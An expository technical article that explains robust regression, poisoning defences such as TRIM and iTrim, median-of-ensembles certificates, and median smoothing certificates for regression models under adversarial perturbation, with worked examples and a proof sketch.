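# Robust Regression and Median Smoothing as Defences Against Adversarial Perturbation

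## What an attack on a regression model is, and what a guarantee against it says

Robust regression and median smoothing are defences for models that predict numbers, and both limit how far an attacker can shift a prediction. Robust regression protects training by fitting the model so that a minority of tampered data points has little effect on the result. Median smoothing protects a model that has already been trained. It adds different random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and returns the median of the outputs. Both methods borrow from robust statistics, the study of summaries that a few extreme values cannot move far from the rest of the data.

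A regression model takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns a number on a continuous scale, such as a person's age or tomorrow's output from a wind farm. A classifier returns one label from a fixed set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Many systems do both. An object detector classifies each object in an image and also returns the corner coordinates of a box around it, which *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats as regression outputs.

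### Why the guarantee needs two numbers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to shift the prediction. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes. Success is harder to define for regression because, as *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) points out, one must expect some change in the output for any change in the input. If an age estimate moves from 34.0 to 34.1, the model has not failed, and if it jumps to 61, the model clearly has, but the model itself provides no threshold between the two.

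Papers use different criteria for attacks on regression models. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) sets a threshold θ and looks for a changed image that moves the output by at least θ. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) defines the adversarial example as the input within a distance ε of the original that causes the largest deviation in the output. For attackers who want a particular wrong answer, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) scores attacks by how close they bring a forecast to a chosen value or range. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) takes the worst squared error within a radius r of each input and averages it over inputs, which gives the ordinary squared error when r is zero.

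An average of that kind can hide a disaster at one input, so a guarantee for a single prediction has to take another form. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, call a regression model f (ε, δ)-robust at an input x if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < ε.

Here ε is the maximum size of the perturbation, and δ is the largest change in the output that the user will accept. The matching definition for classifiers has only ε, because the label must stay the same.

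For a fixed ε, the inequality gives a certificate, which is a proved bound on how far the prediction can move. For example, if an age model outputs 34 on the unperturbed input, a certificate might place its output between 31 and 38 for every perturbation smaller than 0.5. For a fixed tolerance, the inequality gives a certified radius, which is the largest perturbation size for which the prediction provably stays within that tolerance. In this example, a user who accepts a change of five years either way could take 0.5 as a safe radius, and perhaps a larger one. A model with several outputs may need several tolerances, and *RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) gives each output its own, with a single radius for the input.

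### What the attacker can change

An attacker can alter an input to a trained model at prediction time, which NIST calls evasion. In poisoning, the attacker instead inserts or modifies training data so that the model itself is wrong. Guarantees against the two attacks require different proofs. A proof against evasion compares one model's outputs at two nearby inputs. For poisoning, the proof must compare the model trained on the poisoned data with the model that clean data would have produced, and the input at prediction time may be ordinary.

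The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker is assumed able to make, usually along with an assumption about what the attacker knows. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the regression model but can move the input only a bounded distance. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST explains that assuming such "white-box" attacks is a way to test a system against the worst case.

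Two measures of distance are common. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. If an attacker changes an input of three numbers by (1, −2, 2), the ℓ2 norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and the ℓ∞ norm is 2. If the attacker instead adds 3 to the third number only, both norms are 3. A threat model that allows every perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to 3 includes both changes, while one that allows ℓ∞ norm up to 2 includes only the first. The ℓ∞ model also includes a change of 2 to every coordinate, which the ℓ2 model excludes because its Euclidean length is about 3.46, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

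The gap between the norms becomes very large on images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, with brightness running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 steps gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 8/255, or about 0.03, but an ℓ2 norm of about 12, because there are some 150,000 values. A certificate for small ℓ2 perturbations may therefore not cover a faint change spread over the whole picture.

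### Surviving attacks and proving a bound

Most defences are empirical, meaning that their designers attacked them and the attacks failed. The best known is adversarial training, which generates perturbed inputs during training and teaches the model the right answer for them. Cohen and colleagues point out that when an empirical defence holds, this shows only that a specific attack found no damaging perturbation, and a better attack might find one.

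Researchers have kept finding better attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this pattern back to ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, all of which adaptive attackers could evade. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an adversary who knows the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to run such attacks themselves, and circumvented all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, so passing a standard set of attacks would not show that a new defence is safe. These results mostly concern classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to regression.

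A certificate replaces the list of failed attacks with a proof about every perturbation in the threat model. Einziger and colleagues, for example, certify gradient boosted regressors, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their tool writes the model as a logical formula, adds the statement that some perturbation smaller than ε moves the output by δ or more, and passes both to an automatic solver, which either finds such a perturbation or proves that none exists. Exact methods like this scale poorly. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had worked on neural networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Other methods are conservative, meaning that they may fail to certify a safe input but do not certify an unsafe one.

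Any certificate has two limits. First, it covers only the perturbations in its threat model. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that exceeds the certified norm bounds with changes that are still hard to see. Second, a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is accurate, a distinction that Rosenfeld (2020) stresses for classifiers in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. If an age model returns 34 for a woman of 60, a tight certificate around 34 only confirms that no small perturbation will change the answer much.

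### Why the median resists outliers

Suppose a model runs on five noisy copies of an input and returns 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, which must be combined into one prediction. The mean is their sum divided by five. The median is the middle value after sorting. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest; here it drops one value at each end. All three give 12. The table shows what happens to each as an adversary replaces the largest values with 1,000.

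| Outputs | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 1,000 | 209.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 1,000, 1,000 | 406.6 | 12 | 341 |
| 10, 11, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 604.2 | 1,000 | 670.3 |

A single bad value can shift the mean by any amount, because the mean depends on the size of every value. The median depends on rank, so once a value lies above the middle, raising it further does not change the median. The trimmed mean tolerates as many bad values at one end as it discards there. Beyond that number, bad values can shift it by any amount, as they can the mean.

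The median can still move. If the adversary replaces the 10 with 1,000, the sorted list becomes 11, 12, 13, 14, 1,000 and the median rises to 13, the next unaltered value. The size of this shift depends on how close together the values in the middle of the list are.

The breakdown point measures this resistance as the share of the values that an adversary must control to move a summary without limit. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971, and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Sources define it in two ways. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* takes the smallest share whose corruption causes breakdown, which for five values is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, takes the largest share that can be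 corrupted without causing breakdown, which gives 0 and 2/5. The two counts always differ by one value, so as the sample grows, both tend to 0 for the mean and one half for the median.

The MIT notes also prove that the median is the best choice among order statistics, the values at given ranks in a sorted sample. To push the j-th smallest of n values down without limit, an adversary must move j values down; to push it up without limit, the adversary must move n − j + 1 values up. The adversary can choose the direction that requires changing fewer values, and the middle rank makes that smaller number as large as possible. More elaborate summaries cannot do much better if they shift with the data, meaning that adding 5 to every value raises the summary by 5. If half the values in a sample are near 12 and half are near a million, either half could be the uncorrupted one, and no such summary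 can stay close to both.

Breakdown points are of little use when outputs are confined to a fixed range, such as coordinates inside an image, because those outputs cannot move without limit. A more important problem for median smoothing is that an attacker who perturbs an input changes every noisy copy of it at once, so no majority of values is left untouched. A certificate therefore needs a rule that converts the size of a perturbation into the share of outputs it can push past a given value.

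### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

That rule came from work on classifiers, and it uses percentiles and the function Φ. The 84th percentile of a set of outputs is the value that 84% of them are at or below, and the median is the 50th percentile. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

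Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. Earlier researchers had proposed it with looser bounds, and Cohen and colleagues proved the tight one. Their method adds Gaussian noise of spread σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has probability at least p under the noise. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r shifts the centre of the noise by r, which can lower the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst. The label cannot change while this bound stays above one half, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the radius is about 0.5. The proof does not depend on the classifier's inner workings, so it applies to networks far too large for exact methods. Nobody can compute p exactly for such a network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and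 accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of test images, compared with 67% accuracy without an attack.

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues note that majority voting does not apply to regression, because outputs such as 41.2, 41.3 and 40.9 may never repeat. Chiang and colleagues found that extreme outputs can skew the mean badly enough to leave only loose bounds, so they took the median of the noisy outputs instead. They used the same relation between perturbation length and probability to bound how far the median can move.

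## Robust regression when training data have been tampered with

Robust regression defends against poisoning by changing how the model is fitted. Least squares, the most common fitting method, has no protection against bad training points. It chooses the model with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between a training point's recorded output and the model's prediction.

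Suppose five training points, written as (input, output), are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). Least squares returns the line y = x, which passes through all of them. If an attacker changes the last output from 5 to 50, the fitted line becomes y = 10x − 18, and the prediction at x = 1 drops from 1 to −8. The slope equals one fifth of the last output, so the attacker can produce any slope by choosing that one number. This happens because least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals. The bad point's residual from the original line is 45, which adds 2,025 to the sum, so moving the line towards that point lowers the total even though the fit to the other four gets much worse.

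### Losses that limit the effect of a bad point

Write r₁, …, rₙ for the residuals of n training points. Least absolute deviations drops the squares and minimises

|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|.

If the model is a single constant, the median of the outputs minimises this sum, so the method is the median's counterpart in regression. On the five points, it returns y = x whether the last output is 5, 50 or 5 million.

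Huber's loss, which dates from 1964, is a compromise between squares and absolute values. Each residual r contributes

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k,

where the user chooses the threshold k. Small residuals count as they do in least squares, which suits ordinary measurement noise, while the cost of a large residual grows only in proportion to its size. With k = 1 and a last output of 50, the fitted line is y = 1.5x − 1. It has moved a little from y = x, but it moves no further however high the attacker raises that output.

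Least trimmed squares sorts the squared residuals from smallest to largest and adds up only the h smallest:

r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎, with h < n.

The n − h points that fit worst have no effect. With h = 4, the method excludes the altered point in the example and returns y = x.

All three methods resist an extreme output. Least absolute deviations and Huber's loss still fail if the attacker can also choose an extreme input, because a point's pull on the slope can grow with the size of its input. This pull is the rate at which the point's contribution to the total loss changes as the slope changes. Under Huber's loss, it is at most k times the size of the point's input.

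Suppose the attacker moves the fifth point to (100, −100). The four good points, with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, can pull on the slope with a combined strength of at most 10k. The bad point pulls with strength 100k whenever its residual exceeds k. The pulls must cancel at the best fit, so the bad point's residual can be at most k/10, and the line has to pass almost exactly through that point. Under least absolute deviations, the line passes exactly through the bad point and (2, 2), which gives a slope of about −1.04 even though the good points trend upward.

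Least trimmed squares with h = 4 discards the point at (100, −100) just as it discarded the earlier one. With h a little over half of n, its breakdown point is close to one half, even when the attacker controls the inputs. But finding the best 40 points out of 50 by trying every subset would take about 10 billion fits. The method also keeps any bad point that lies close to the fitted line.

### TRIM

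Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted trimming to deliberate attacks on linear regression. Their defence, TRIM, assumes that N training points include p from an attacker, which leaves n = N − p clean ones. It looks for the n points and the model that together give the smallest loss. For a plain linear model, this is least trimmed squares with h = n. TRIM also works with models that add a penalty for large weights, such as ridge regression and LASSO. To avoid trying every subset, it alternates between two easy problems:

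1. Pick n of the N points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N points under that model.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The procedure always stops, and it took at most a few dozen rounds in the experiments. But it may stop at a local optimum, and the theorem covers only the global optimum. If α = p/n, the theorem guarantees that the global optimum's mean squared error on some set of (1 − α)n clean points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. At α = 20%, this factor is 1.25.

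Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three datasets: 5,700 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, with the dose as the output; 887,383 loans, with the interest rate as the output; and 1,460 house sales. They used 1,400 records from each and added 4% to 20% poisoned data. Their strongest attack took real training points, altered their outputs, and then adjusted each point to do the most damage, retraining the model as it went. At 20% poisoning, LASSO's predicted warfarin dose changed by about 139% or more for half the patients.

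On house prices, the attack multiplied the mean squared error of ridge regression by 60. Huber regression increased the error further, to 3.28 times that of the undefended model. RANSAC, which repeatedly fits random samples and looks for points that disagree with the fit, did better, but its error was still 4.66 times the clean model's. TRIM's error was never more than about 1% above the clean model's, and in one case was 6.42% below it.

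Jagielski and colleagues attribute Huber regression's failure to poisoned points that resemble the training data too closely to look like outliers. Leverage may also be part of the explanation. They scaled every input to lie between 0 and 1, but observed that the most effective poisoned points sit near the corners of that range, where many inputs are extreme at once.

### What later work found about TRIM

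TRIM needs to be told how many points to discard, which a real defender would not know. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error rose when the guess was too low, because poisoned points stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed good points. Their variant, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of increasing guesses and tracks the training error. In their tests this error fell steeply until the poisoned points were gone and then levelled off, so iTrim stops at the first guess where the error has nearly stopped falling.

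They tested iTrim against their own attack, which copies ordinary inputs and moves their outputs to the opposite end of the allowed range. On average over 26 datasets, adding 4% of such points doubled the mean squared error of most of the seven kinds of model they tried. On the warfarin data, adding 2% raised the median of the seven models' average errors from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. For comparison, 59 groups had contributed to that dataset, so an average contributor supplied about 2% of it.

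Without any cleaning, Huber regression's error on the warfarin data rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. This fits the leverage argument, because these poisoned points had extreme outputs but ordinary inputs. It also means that a good result for Huber regression under one attack is weak evidence of how it will perform under another.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) set a harder test for defences in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Earlier attacks aimed only to maximise damage, which tends to put poisoned points where a defender can spot them. The new attack does less damage per point to lower the risk of detection, and makes up the difference with more points. They argue that poisoning more points is realistic for sensor data because many devices come from the same few suppliers and share the same weaknesses. The attacker in their experiments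 knew the training data and the model but not the defence. They report that the attack got past existing defences, and that in some cases a defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

Discarding the worst-fitting points cannot help much when the poisoned points fit reasonably well. iTrim probably has the same difficulty, since it relies on a sharp drop in training error as poisoned points are removed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which assesses each point against the model's uncertainty about its prediction and does not need an estimate of how many points are poisoned. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many poisoned points. But it is an empirical defence, and a later attack may defeat it, as the stealthy attack defeated earlier defences.

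### A certificate from the median of many models

TRIM's theorem bounds an average error, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any one patient's dose. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to neural networks, with an upper bound on their mean squared error under poisoning. To certify individual predictions, Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) splits the training data into separate blocks, trains one model on each, and predicts the median of the models' outputs.

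The rule that assigns a point to a block depends only on that point, so adding or removing one point does not move the others to different blocks. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same block always produces the same model. One insertion or deletion can then affect only one model, and the proof holds even if that model's output changes to any other number.

If the outputs of 101 models for some input are sorted, the median is the 51st. Ten insertions or deletions can change at most ten models. In the worst case, the attacker makes ten of the lower outputs enormous, and the median becomes the original 61st output. Making ten of the higher outputs very small instead lowers the median to the original 41st. If the original 41st and 61st outputs are house prices of $290,000 and $312,000, no ten insertions or deletions can move the prediction outside that range. Replacing a point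 counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, which may land in different blocks. Ten replacements could therefore affect 20 models and move the median as far as the original 31st or 71st output.

More generally, suppose the user wants the prediction to stay at or below some limit, and m of the T models currently do, with T odd. The median stays within the limit for any number of insertions and deletions up to

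R = m − (T + 1)/2.

With T = 101 and m = 61, R is 10. A lower limit works the same way, and a two-sided guarantee uses the smaller of the two R values.

Hammoudeh and Lowd built six regressors on this idea. The regressors differ in where the values come from and how much harm one change can do.

| Regressor | Values whose median it returns | What one insertion or deletion can do |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-CR | Outputs of the k nearest training points | Swap one value |
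| Region-based neighbours | Outputs of all training points in a region around the input | Add or remove one value |
| PCR | Models trained on separate blocks | Change one model completely |
| W-PCR | Models trained on separate blocks | Change one model, if that model is fragile enough |
| OCR | Models trained on overlapping data | Change several models completely |
| W-OCR | Models trained on overlapping data | Change several models, if they are fragile enough |

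For the same set of values, the region-based method tolerates about twice as many changes as kNN-CR, because a swap both removes a good value and adds a bad one. The "W" methods drop the assumption that a single change ruins a model. In the example with m = 61, suppose that each of the 61 models within the limit needs two changes before its output passes that limit. The attacker must then make 22 changes to ruin 11 of them, so R rises from 10 to 21. However, proving that a model can survive one deletion takes a lot of computation, because the method retrains the model once for every point in its training set, leaving that point out each time. The method also covers deletions only. When the models' training sets overlap, computing the exact R becomes NP-hard, so Hammoudeh and Lowd use an optimisation solver with a time limit, which still returns a valid lower bound.

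They tested five of the six methods, all but the region-based one, on five regression datasets and one dataset of spam emails. A prediction counted as certified only if it provably stayed close to the true value, for example within 15% of a house's price or three years of a country's life expectancy. This requirement rules out certificates for stable but wrong answers. On the life expectancy data and on house prices in Ames, Iowa, W-OCR certified half of the test predictions against the deletion of 1% of the training data, about 26 points out of 2,600. On the Ames data, kNN-CR certified 30% of predictions against insertions and deletions amounting to 4% of the training data.

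Against small attacks, the ensembles certified up to 3.5 times as many predictions as kNN-CR, but kNN-CR's strongest certificates generally covered much larger attacks. Adding models to an ensemble raises the largest possible R but leaves each model with less data, which reduced the ensembles' peak certified accuracy by up to 28%.

Splitting the data can also weaken the guarantee, because an attacker only has to corrupt about half the models, and so about half the blocks. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that dividing a nearest-neighbour regressor into many small ones would roughly halve its certified robustness. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers when the attacker can change only training labels. One model trained on all the data had significantly higher certified accuracy than an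 ensemble trained on parts of it. Splitting may therefore be worthwhile mainly for models that nobody can yet certify as a single model trained on all the data.

### How much corruption any method can tolerate

A high breakdown point guarantees only that an estimate cannot move without limit. A stricter test is whether the estimate still approaches the truth as data accumulate. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) works out how many corrupted points a method can tolerate and still pass this test. The paper assumes that the true relationship is a smooth curve of unknown shape. The attacker may change q of the n outputs to any values between −M and M but cannot change the inputs.

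Their positive result concerns the smoothing spline, a standard method that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on curvature. Let λ be the weight of that penalty, σ² the variance of the ordinary noise and C a measure of the true curve's total curvature. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared error, averaged along the curve, is at most

λC + σ²/(nλ^(1/4)) + q²(M² + σ²)/(n²λ^(1/2)).

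The three terms come from smoothing too much, from noise and from the attack. A larger λ reduces the attack term by spreading each point's influence more thinly, but also makes the curve stiffer. With a suitable λ, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that q/n does too. If q is no larger than n^0.4, which is 100 for 100,000 points, the attack does not slow the rate at which the error shrinks.

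The limit M is why a method based on squared errors can resist an attacker here, even though one bad output distorted the five-point line. Moradi and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that a defender can easily detect and remove absurdly large values. Once outputs are limited, a vanishing share of bad points has a vanishing effect on a curve that averages over many neighbours. Their result does not cover an attacker who can also choose extreme inputs.

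The negative result applies to every method. Two candidate curves can be identical except for a bump on one of them, about q/n wide and q/n high. Only about q training points fall under the bump, so the attacker can alter those outputs until both curves would produce the same data, which makes the true curve impossible to identify. No method can therefore guarantee an average squared error below a constant times (q/n)³, or a worst squared error along the curve below a constant times (q/n)². If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 5%, neither limit shrinks as more data arrive. The smoothing spline thus tolerates as much corruption as any method can, although for q above n^0.4 its error may shrink more slowly than the best achievable rate.

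### Clean training does not protect the input

Every method described here defends the fitted model, but even a perfectly fitted model can respond strongly to a small change in its input. If a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a correct weight of 0.01, an attacker who raises every input by 0.03 raises the prediction by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, although no single input has changed noticeably. Taking the median of 101 models does not prevent this, because every model receives the same perturbed input and all 101 outputs can shift in the same direction.

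## How median smoothing bounds a prediction

Smoothing defends against perturbed inputs, which robust regression does not. The base model f is the trained model before smoothing. Smoothing runs f on noisy copies x + G of an input x, where G is isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same spread σ in every input direction. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the copies become x + δ + G, but f is unchanged. The original and shifted distributions of copies overlap unless δ is long compared with σ. The attack therefore only changes how often f receives inputs from each region, and that change has a provable bound that holds for any f.

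The running example is a base model that locates the right edge of a bounding box in an image 640 pixels wide, so its output lies between 0 and 640. The noise has σ = 0.25, and the attacker can add any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε = 0.36. Chiang and colleagues used these settings for object detectors. The noisy outputs average 320, the middle of the image.

### The bound for mean smoothing

Mean smoothing returns the average of the noisy outputs, g(x). Suppose every output of the base model lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Let q = (g(x) − l)/(u − l) be the mean's position in that range, so that q is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. Chiang and colleagues show that, under any perturbation of length at most ε, the mean stays between

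l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) and l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ).

In the example, q is 0.5, so Φ⁻¹(q) is 0. The ratio ε/σ is 0.36/0.25 = 1.44, and Φ(−1.44) and Φ(1.44) are about 0.075 and 0.925. Multiplying by 640 gives a guaranteed interval of about 48 to 592. This covers 85% of the image, so it gives almost no information about where the edge is.

The width of the interval depends on where the mean falls. If the noisy outputs averaged 32 instead of 320, q would be 0.05 and the guarantee would run from about 1 to 268, half as wide. A box near the side of an image thus gets a tighter certificate than an equally stable box in the middle. The width also depends on the limits on the model's output. If the model could place an edge outside the image, anywhere from −320 to 960, a mean of 320 would still be in the middle of the range, but the interval would double in width and run from −224 to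 864. Without limits on the output, this bound gives no guarantee.

The bound depends on the outputs only through their average, g(x), so how tightly they cluster has no effect on it. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the information this loses with a classifier whose confidence score is 0.55 on every noisy copy. Because Gaussian noise can reach any point, the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere, and no perturbation can change the average. But a bound that uses only the average has to hold for every model with that average. One such model scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with 55% of the noisy copies on the side that scores 1. A perturbation of 0.13σ can lower that model's average to 0.5.

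The same kind of model explains the interval from 48 to 592. Suppose a base model returns 0 on one side of a flat boundary through x and 640 on the other. Half the noisy copies fall on each side, so the mean is 320. A perturbation of length 0.36 directly towards the 640 side puts 92.5% of the copies there and raises the mean to 592. A model whose noisy outputs all lie near 320 behaves very differently but has the same mean before the perturbation.

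### Percentile smoothing

Percentile smoothing returns the p-th percentile of the noisy outputs, where p is written as a fraction. Median smoothing is the case p = 0.5. For outputs that vary continuously, the p-th percentile is usually a single value.

Discrete outputs need more care. Suppose the base model returns 100 on 30% of the noisy copies and 500 on the other 70%. The share of outputs at or below a value y is 30% until y reaches 500, where it jumps to 100%, so no value has exactly half the outputs at or below it. Chiang and colleagues therefore define two versions of the percentile with inequalities. In words, they are:

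- The upper version is the smallest value y for which at least a share p of the outputs is at or below y.
- The lower version is the largest value y for which at most a share p of the outputs is strictly below y.

Both versions of the median are 500 in this example. They differ only when the outputs leave a gap at exactly the share p. If the base model returned 100 on half the copies and 500 on the other half, the upper version would be 100 and the lower version 500. Each version is named for the end of the certificate that uses it, so the upper version can be the smaller number. Using them this way keeps the certificate as narrow as the proof allows.

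### The theorem

For isotropic Gaussian noise, Chiang and colleagues prove that a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε cannot move the p-th percentile outside the range between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs. Those two percentiles are

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so the lower and upper percentiles are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the median after any allowed attack lies between about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs before the attack. If those outputs are normally distributed with mean 320 and standard deviation 10, the percentiles are 1.44 standard deviations below and above the mean, so the certificate runs from 305.6 to 334.4.

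The published statement covers perturbations of length strictly below ε, where it holds for both versions of the percentile. At exactly ε, the upper limit still holds for the upper version and the lower limit for the lower version. The two versions are equal when the outputs have no gap at the share p.

The next table compares the two kinds of smoothing for several sets of noisy outputs, all with a mean of 320 and the same σ and ε.

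| Noisy outputs | Range for the mean | Range for the median |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly 320 | 48 to 592 | 320 to 320 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 48 to 592 | 305.6 to 334.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 50 | 48 to 592 | 248 to 392 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 640 | 48 to 592 | 48 to 592 |
| Half at 0 and half at 640 | 48 to 592 | 0 to 640 |

Median smoothing gives a much tighter certificate than mean smoothing when the outputs cluster, but has no advantage when they spread evenly over the whole range. When the outputs concentrate at the two extremes, mean smoothing gives the tighter certificate. A well-trained detector that can still detect the object despite the noise should produce clustered outputs, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

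The comparison also puts the mean at a slight disadvantage, because the weak bound uses only the average of the outputs. Kumar and colleagues derived a stronger bound from the share of outputs above each of many thresholds. For normal outputs with standard deviation 10, exact shares and closely spaced thresholds, it would keep the mean within about 305.6 to 334.4 as well. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) bounds the mean using the variance and gradient instead. Much of the median's advantage in the table therefore comes from using a certificate based on the distribution of the outputs.

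### The proof

The proof reduces a question about numbers to a question about a single probability. The steps below derive the upper end of the certificate, each with values from the example, where the outputs are normal with standard deviation 10.

1. Fix a threshold T equal to the upper percentile in the theorem, which is 334.4 in the example. T is computed from the original input and stays the same when the attacker perturbs it.
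2. Define a yes-or-no function that equals 1 at a point z if f(z) ≤ T, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the noisy copies of x is S(x), the probability that a noisy output is at or below T. In the example, S(x) = 0.925.
3. Bound how fast that probability can change. For any perturbation δ, Φ⁻¹(S(x + δ)) is at least Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ. In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44 and ‖δ‖/σ is at most 1.44, so Φ⁻¹(S(x + δ)) is at least 0, and S(x + δ) is at least 0.5.
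4. Invert the result to get back to a percentile. At least half the outputs after the attack are at or below 334.4. The median is the smallest value with at least half the outputs at or below it, so it cannot be above 334.4.

The same argument gives the lower bound. Before the attack, 7.5% of the outputs are below 305.6. The attack can raise that share to at most 50%, so the median cannot drop below 305.6.

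The proof uses the median's resistance to extreme values in step 2, where an output of 335 and an output of a million both count as 0. The yes-or-no function ranges only from 0 to 1, and a bound on an average works well when the range is this narrow.

Justifying step 3 requires finding the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that could fall in the region where f(z) ≤ T. The base model is a black box, so this region could have any shape. We know only that 92.5% of the noisy copies of x fall in it.

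To answer it, compare how likely the noise is to land near a point z after the attack and before it. The ratio of the two densities is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Points ahead of x in that direction become more likely, and points behind it become less likely. The region that loses the most must therefore consist of the points with the lowest ratios. Suppose a region included some points with a high ratio and left out others with a low ratio. Swapping them, in amounts that were equally likely before the attack, would keep the original 92.5% and reduce the share after the attack. Once no such swap is left, the region is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

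For a flat boundary, only the noise in the direction of δ matters. This noise has standard deviation 0.25, so a boundary with 92.5% of the copies behind it must lie 1.44 × 0.25 = 0.36 ahead of x. An attack of length 0.36 moves the centre of the noise onto the boundary, so half the copies fall on each side, which gives the 0.5 in step 3. Any other region that contains 92.5% of the copies before the attack still contains at least half of them afterwards.

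The flat boundary also explains why the number of inputs does not appear in the theorem. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 length of about 97, some 270 times the longest perturbation in the example. Nearly all of that noise is at right angles to the attack and cancels out of the ratio. Only the noise along the attack's direction affects the ratio, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of inputs.

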